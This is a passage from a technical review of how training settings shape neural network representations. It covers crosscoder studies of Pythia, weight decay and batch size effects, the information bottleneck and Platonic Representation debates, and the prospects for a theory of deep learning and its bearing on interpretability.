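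Effective rank can also hide which directions matter, because a task may not need the directions that contribute most to the measured variance. Pythia-1B scored 83.8% on multiple-choice science questions. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance lowered this to 22.5%, about what guessing would give, while removing those ten raised it slightly to 84.9%.

Researchers can follow individual features through training with a crosscoder, a separate model that reconstructs the activations of many checkpoints from one shared list of sparse features. Each feature has the same activity at every checkpoint, but its direction and strength can vary between checkpoints. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each model.

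Very early in training, both models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow one another. Most features that weren't present at initialization began to form around step 1,000. Feature directions after that point were nearly perpendicular to those before it, and from then on they rotated only gradually. This is hard to reconcile with lazy training, at least in the middle layers. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features had existed since initialization.

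Simpler features tended to appear earlier in training. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while features that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. However, across 100 randomly chosen features in Pythia-160M, the correlation between complexity and the time of peak strength was only 0.31, and the complexity ratings came from another language model. The evidence that the features affect behavior is stronger, since removing a few dozen of them disrupted tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject.

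In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied the middle layers of three models with about a billion weights each. They estimated how much each feature helped with subject–verb agreement at different checkpoints.

| Model | Checkpoints studied, in training tokens |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
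| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between the first and third checkpoints. It relied early on features for particular word pieces, such as "-ans", and later more on features for grammatical categories, such as prepositions and plural nouns for people. In BLOOM, which was trained on text in many languages, some features for single languages were replaced by shared ones. These changes continued after accuracy had leveled off. Bayazit and colleagues caution that features from very early checkpoints are hard to interpret and that labeling them is partly subjective.

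The timing matches well across these studies. A Pythia training step covers about 2 million tokens, so step 1,000 comes after about 2 billion, when Pythia-1B was quickly learning grammatical agreement. But all of these studies use Pythia models, which share their training data and its order, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears. Observing these runs also can't show whether features would form later if the learning rate ramped up more slowly.

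### Changing the settings

*PolyPythias* (2025) tested whether the random seed affects the timing of the main learning phases. Across fifty runs with models of different sizes, the phases came at consistent times, except in a few unstable runs. The timing therefore doesn't depend much on the seed, but these runs don't show how it depends on settings that developers choose.

Han and colleagues varied weight decay while training Llama-2 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 billion. Stronger decay made the representations more linearly separable and helped the models learn new tasks when training continued. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 1.0, ten times the usual default, worked best for later tasks. For OLMo-2 trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.3 worked best, even though 0.1 gave a lower loss before the additional training.

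This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that class separation hurts transfer. That finding applied mainly to frozen networks, while Han and colleagues continued training the whole model.

The best weight decay also depends on whether the model sees its data repeatedly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses a weight decay of 0.1 for its single-pass baseline. The best value was 1.6 for a model with 300 million weights that made 16 passes, and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion weights that made 8 passes. Results from small networks that pass through the same examples hundreds of times may therefore be a poor guide to language models trained with the usual single pass.

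The broadest controlled comparison is *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026), which covers 108 OLMo-style models in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million non-embedding weights. All had six layers and were trained with AdamW. For each size, the researchers varied one setting at a time, except that they raised the batch size and the number of training tokens together.

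Researchers measured the effective rank of the last layer's activations at the final token and of the output matrix, which turns the last hidden layer into a score for every token.

| Setting | Values | Output matrix | Last-layer activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32 to 512 sequences | Higher rank with larger batches | Little change |
| Weight decay | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 | Lower rank with weaker decay | Higher rank with strong decay |
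| Peak learning rate | Three per model size | Small, inconsistent changes | Inconsistent |
| Final learning rate | 0%, 1% or 10% of the peak | Somewhat higher rank at 10% | Lower rank with a higher final rate |
| Training tokens | 8 to 128 billion | Higher rank with more tokens | Inconsistent |

Rank was higher in two comparisons, and batch size is the most likely common cause because it rose in both. In the first, models trained on 8 billion tokens took about 122,000 steps at a batch size of 32 but only 7,600 at 512. The large-batch models might have a high rank partly because they moved less from their random starting point, where a matrix uses its directions fairly evenly. In the second, training on 128 billion tokens with batches of 512 also took about 122,000 steps, yet the rank was still higher than with 8 billion tokens and batches of 32. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that common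 tokens dominate the gradients of small batches and push many tokens' output weights in similar directions.

The weight-decay result is the opposite of the L2 minimum's prediction. But that prediction is for converged networks without residual connections, and AdamW's weight decay isn't equivalent to an L2 penalty. Strong decay may also limit the direction that all the output vectors share, which the previous section linked to Adam. In one model with 4 million weights, two tokens' output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91.

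None of the geometric measures reliably predicted performance. Among models with 4 million weights and a loss of around 6.5, the output matrix's effective rank ranged from about 10% to 80% of its maximum. Across the whole suite, effective rank had a rank correlation of −0.70 with loss, but this weakened to −0.13 after Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for the training settings. For the last layer's activity, the correlation went from 0.77 to −0.12. The settings seem to affect both geometry and performance, which makes the two look more closely related than they are.

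One comparison also suggests that low rank alone isn't enough to cause poor performance. Late in training, Pythia-14M's loss gets worse as the rank of its output matrix drops sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration except for the arrangement of its attention layers, and neither change occurred. When they used less data and smaller batches, the rank became very low, but the loss didn't get worse.

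These models are very small, and the study measures only the output end, so it doesn't show how batch size or weight decay changes the middle layers, where Ge and Bayazit traced their features. Even within the suite, batch size had only a marginal effect on the output matrix's rank in the larger models. The models with 75 million weights were the only ones in which rank remained significantly correlated with performance after controlling for the settings (−0.48, from just 18 models). Extending either result to a model with billions of weights would therefore be risky.

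## Why is there still no precise account?

One can work out on paper how raising the batch size from 32 to 512 changes a hidden layer in the identity network, but nobody can do this for a large language model. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the complexity of training, which involves nonlinear interactions among enormous numbers of weights. That is true but very general, and several narrower obstacles explain where existing theories stop applying.

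### Two kinds of solvable model

Most of the exact results so far come from deep linear networks, which are linear in the data, or from lazy networks, which are linear in the weights. Practical networks are nonlinear in both the data and the weights. Finding a general solvable model with this property is first on Simon and colleagues' list of open problems.

A single ReLU unit shows what goes wrong. In a linear network with squared loss, the data affect training only through the matrices $C$ and $S$, which one can compute in advance. For a ReLU unit with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $a$, gradient flow instead gives

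$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -a\;\mathbb E\big[e(x)\,x\,\mathbf 1(w\cdot x>0)\big],$$

where $e(x)$ is the output error and the last factor is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. The average covers only the inputs that activate the unit, and this set changes whenever $w$ turns. Two fixed matrices are therefore no longer enough. One would need to know the average over every half of the input space that the unit might come to select.

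Theorists often assume that inputs follow a normal distribution, partly because many of these averages then have simple formulas. Under this assumption, they have proved that nonlinear networks can learn some targets from fewer examples than kernel methods need. Other solvable cases include networks whose units square their input, modular arithmetic, and simplified versions of attention. Each isolates one nonlinear mechanism, and according to Simon and colleagues, no framework unites them. Many also have only one hidden layer, so they can't explain how computation is divided among several nonlinear layers.

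### What would a theory need to know about the data?

Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target $y$ is their product. The averages of $y\,x_1$ and $y\,x_2$ are both zero, so $C$ is zero, as it would be if the targets were random. A linear network learns nothing from these data, but a ReLU network can learn the task perfectly. The useful information is in the average of $y\,x_1x_2$, which equals 1.

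A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers. Pairs of these numbers give about 4.7 million averages, and triples give 4.8 billion, so a workable theory would have to rely on a small selection of them. Simon and colleagues think that networks often learn from a small set of statistics, but nobody knows in general which ones. They may also differ between architectures and stages of training.

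Researchers know some regularities in data. Images and sounds have power-law spectra and similar structure at several scales, while word frequencies in text follow a power law. Images and text are also hierarchical, with larger parts composed of smaller ones. But these facts are too loose to determine a hidden layer's geometry. The loss of language models falls as a power of their size, and no theory can reliably predict even that exponent from the dataset in realistic settings. Predicting a layer's geometry is presumably harder than predicting one number.

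### Which directions count as features?

Researchers use the word "feature" in several ways. In work on lazy and rich training, learning features just means that the hidden activity changes substantially. The neural feature ansatz concerns the directions to which the output is most sensitive. Crosscoders are trained to find directions that are each active on only a few inputs.

These meanings are not equivalent, even in a layer with two units. Suppose the layer represents three features as arrows of length 1, 120 degrees apart. Each input activates exactly one feature, and all three are equally common. The covariance matrix is then ½ times the identity matrix. Two uncorrelated features at right angles, each with a variance of ½, give the same matrix. A theory could therefore predict the covariance matrix and its effective rank of 2 perfectly without determining whether the layer represents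 two features or three.

The superposition hypothesis is the idea that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as each feature is rarely active. It underlies much of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. But Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that it is unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

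The usual way to find such features is sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes crosscoders. Its results depend on the dictionary's training data. Sharkey and colleagues cite experiments in which dictionaries trained on general text usually had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats did. Dictionaries also miss information the model uses. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activity with a reconstruction from 16 million dictionary features, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% as much computation.

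### Settings that change together

Testing every combination of seven training settings, with three values for each, takes 2,187 training runs. Changing one setting at a time takes only 15 but doesn't show how the settings interact. In the identity network, for example, changing the batch size alters the final solution only if there is weight decay. Even Kulkarni and colleagues' suite of 108 language models raised batch size and training tokens together.

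Theory can separate some of these effects. Under standard scaling, the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider, so when two widths are trained at the same learning rate, some of the difference between them comes from how well each is tuned. Simon and colleagues show that µP largely removes this problem by keeping the best learning rate nearly constant across widths.

Another difficulty is that a single setting can change a representation in several ways at once. If weight decay alters a layer's geometry and also improves accuracy, we can't tell which geometric change helped, or whether any did. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, tried to avoid this problem by penalizing specific geometric properties during training.

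Their main idea is easiest to see with two classes whose average activities are $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. If blurring an image shifts its activity by 1.5 along the first axis, the image can end up on the wrong side. The same shift along the second axis is harmless to a classifier that uses only the first. For classes with shares $p_c$ of the examples and average activities $\mu_c$, their signal–noise penalty is equal to

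$$\sum_c p_c^2\;\mu_c^\top\,\Sigma^{\text{within}}\mu_c,$$

where $\Sigma^{\text{within}}$ is the covariance within classes. It penalizes variation only along the class averages, while the data separation ratio counts variation in every direction. A second penalty, the signal–signal penalty, pushes the class averages toward equal lengths and right angles.

Kirti and Zylberberg applied these penalties to the last hidden layer of ResNet-18 networks. The table shows their results for microscope images of eight types of blood cell, with 11 kinds of corruption at five strengths. All three groups of networks also had an L2 penalty on the weights.

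| | L2 only | L2 and signal–signal | L2 and signal–noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 57.9% | 57.3% | 61.0% |
| Share of corruption's effect along class directions | 61.0% | 57.9% | 16.3% |

The signal–noise penalty moved most of the corruption's effect out of the directions that distinguish the classes. Kirti and Zylberberg then used separate validation images to find the ten directions in which corruption changed the activity most. Removing these directions from the test representations raised the accuracy of the signal–noise networks from 60.9% to 69.3%. It lowered the accuracy of the other networks, presumably because those directions also carried information about the classes.

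This is better evidence than a correlation between geometry and accuracy, because the networks in each comparison differed only in the penalty. But on CIFAR-100, the signal–signal penalty raised the measured separation of signal from noise even more than the signal–noise penalty did, yet it lowered accuracy. A high score on that measure is therefore not enough to improve accuracy, and the signal–noise penalty may help for another reason. The signal–noise penalty also lowered accuracy on clean blood-cell images by 0.4 percentage points. Kirti and Zylberberg describe the three groups as statistically indistinguishable on those images, but the difference is larger than the variation between runs, although they trained only three networks per condition.

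A clean intervention of this kind can show how a geometric property affects a network, but not which training settings produce that property, because the penalty acts on the property directly instead of through those settings.

We learn even less from altering a finished network. Yadav added noise to trained classifiers' representations and found that accuracy fell as the geometry deteriorated, with a correlation of −0.94. Yadav considers this evidence of causation, but noise also destroys information, so accuracy would probably fall anyway. Removing the weakest directions, which Yadav treats as an improvement in geometry, left accuracy almost unchanged.

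### Do hidden layers compress their input?

In the next two disputes, the answer depends on how researchers measure a representation. The first dispute began with *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017), which measured hidden layers by mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks of tanh units on a task with 4,096 possible inputs and sorted each unit's activity into 30 bins to calculate the mutual information.

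Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that training had two phases: a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the labels, and a much longer compression phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. They attributed the compression to the noise in SGD and believed it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit. This pattern would have been a general law about what hidden layers keep and discard.

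Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the result with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018). But when they replaced the tanh units with ReLU units, the compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. It was also absent from ReLU layers in larger networks trained on MNIST, where they estimated the information without bins.

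These networks add no noise to their activity, so if the inputs are continuous, the true mutual information between a hidden layer and the input is typically infinite. Researchers get a finite number only by sorting the activity into bins or treating it as noisy.

A single hidden unit can show the effect. Its input $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, and it computes $\tanh(wx)$ or $\text{ReLU}(wx)$. The table gives the information the unit's output carries about $x$ when the bins are 0.5 wide.

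| Weight $w$ | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 bits | 0.00 bits |
| 0.8 | 2.00 bits | 1.21 bits |
| 10 | 1.26 bits | 3.56 bits |
| 100 | 1.04 bits | 5.33 bits |

The tanh unit loses no information as its weight grows during training, because one can recover $x$ exactly from $\tanh(wx)$ at any of these weights. The unit first appears to gain information, then appears to lose it when the weight is large, because almost all of the activity is then close to −1 or 1 and falls into the two outer bins. ReLU activity has no upper limit, so it keeps spreading over more bins.

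Binning also removes one reason Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby valued mutual information, which is that it stays the same under any invertible transformation of a layer. Rescaling the weights changes the binned version.

Saxe and colleagues found similar compression with full-batch training, which has no minibatch noise. They also found that compression and generalization could each occur without the other. This is strong evidence against the original explanation. However, when only some of the inputs were relevant to the task, hidden layers did lose information about the irrelevant ones, though this happened during fitting instead of afterwards. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019), a review, points out that the results rule out a universal compression phase at the end of training, not compression altogether. The falling data separation ratios described earlier are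 another kind of compression, and they do occur in ReLU networks.

### Do large models learn the same representation?

The second dispute concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They reported that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike, even when one model processes images and the other text. If this convergence were strong, training settings would matter less in large models, and a theory developed for one model would probably apply to others.

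Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can rise simply because models get larger. CKA is a good example. For two unrelated sets of random activations with $d$ independent units and $n$ inputs, it is approximately

$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, the score is about 0.11 for 128 units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096 units. Correlations between activations in real networks lower this baseline, but it still tends to rise with width.

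Depth also inflates the scores, because Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which image belonged to which text and calculated the highest score each time. They then rescaled the real score so that zero corresponds to a level that the shuffled scores rarely exceed. If that level is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes $(0.6-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.2$.

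They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability. The neighbor score is the share of an input's ten nearest neighbors that are the same in both models. Its chance level is about 1%, whatever the width.

| Similarity measure | Before correction | After correction |
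|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbors | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The representations of more capable models therefore match more closely in which inputs are neighbors. There is much less evidence that their overall geometry matches, although a correlation of 0.45 is not zero. Short distances don't seem to match either, since a version of CKA that focuses on them showed no similarity after the correction. Gröger and colleagues see this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, and don't know why models would converge on the same neighbors but not the same geometry.

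Even when two layers have the same neighbors, their distances, effective ranks and data separation ratios can differ. The correction also matters less for some comparisons, such as Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of networks that were trained with nine different losses but all had the same width and depth.

### Is a theory emerging?

A precise account may still be possible despite these obstacles. Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging, and suggest calling it learning mechanics. Their evidence consists of solvable models, simplifying limits such as infinite width, empirical laws, theories of training settings, and patterns that appear in many systems. They expect the theory to predict aggregate quantities, much as the gas laws describe a gas without following its molecules. Researchers would then not need to track each weight, so the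 number of weights would be less of an obstacle.

Simon and colleagues also answer five objections, stated in their own words without citing particular critics. One objection is that researchers have searched for decades without finding a theory. They reply that the field is now much larger, that modern networks offer far more to measure, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. These are good reasons to keep trying, but they aren't evidence of success. Their example of a recently discovered phenomenon is the convergence of representations, but the degree of convergence found depends heavily on how it is measured.

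Another objection is that theorists study models much simpler than language models. Their strongest reply is that partial theories are already useful. For example, developers can use µP to choose a learning rate on a small model and transfer it to a much larger one. But µP only predicts which learning rate will work well and doesn't predict what the hidden layers will represent.

Proponents of learning mechanics argue that different levels of explanation are necessary, in response to the objection that the important questions concern a model's overall behavior. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. The comparison is reasonable, but in making it they concede that their theory alone won't explain what a representation means.

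Simon and colleagues say that the field needs both a theory of learning and a theory of data. The theory of data is largely missing, so they accept most of the objection some critics might raise, that the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of learning.

The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory. This is their least secure answer, because it depends on the pace of AI progress. They also argue that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand, whether a person or an AI system finds it. And if an AI system did find a theory, that would confirm that one exists.

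The case is convincing for quantities such as sharpness and the best learning rate, but weaker for hidden representations. Simon and colleagues themselves describe the neural feature ansatz as heuristic and inexact, and how curvature affects features is still unknown. Many theorists also assume that a finite network roughly approximates an infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and note that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

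### What does the gap cost interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability can make progress without a theory of training. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Researchers can do all three on a trained network without knowing why training produced those parts.

Researchers analyzed a small transformer trained on modular addition and discovered that it added numbers using a Fourier transform, a strategy they understood only in retrospect. Tian proved that each hidden unit in a simpler network should learn a wave of a single frequency, which partly explains why a network would learn this strategy. Nobody has a comparable proof for most of the features researchers find in language models.

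Without a precise account, interpretability researchers can't be sure they are dividing a network into the right parts. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that a theory of why networks generalize could identify the right parts, but they report that existing theories, including the one based on the neural tangent kernel, either haven't produced objects that are easy to use for interpretability or haven't been successfully connected to it. Simon and colleagues add that interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions, are sparse, and are contained in specific components. A theory of training could show when each assumption holds.

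It is also hard to predict when a model will gain a new ability. Induction heads, which are attention circuits that help continue repeated sequences, appear at about the same time as a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, but this doesn't show when a new ability will appear in the next model. Sharkey and colleagues argue that predicting this would require methods that describe how mechanisms change throughout training, as well as better descriptions of finished models.

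Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to existing mechanisms, and that a little more training can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. An accurate description of how a model refuses may therefore become inaccurate after such training. Without a theory of how training changes mechanisms, researchers have to examine the new model to find out whether the description still holds.
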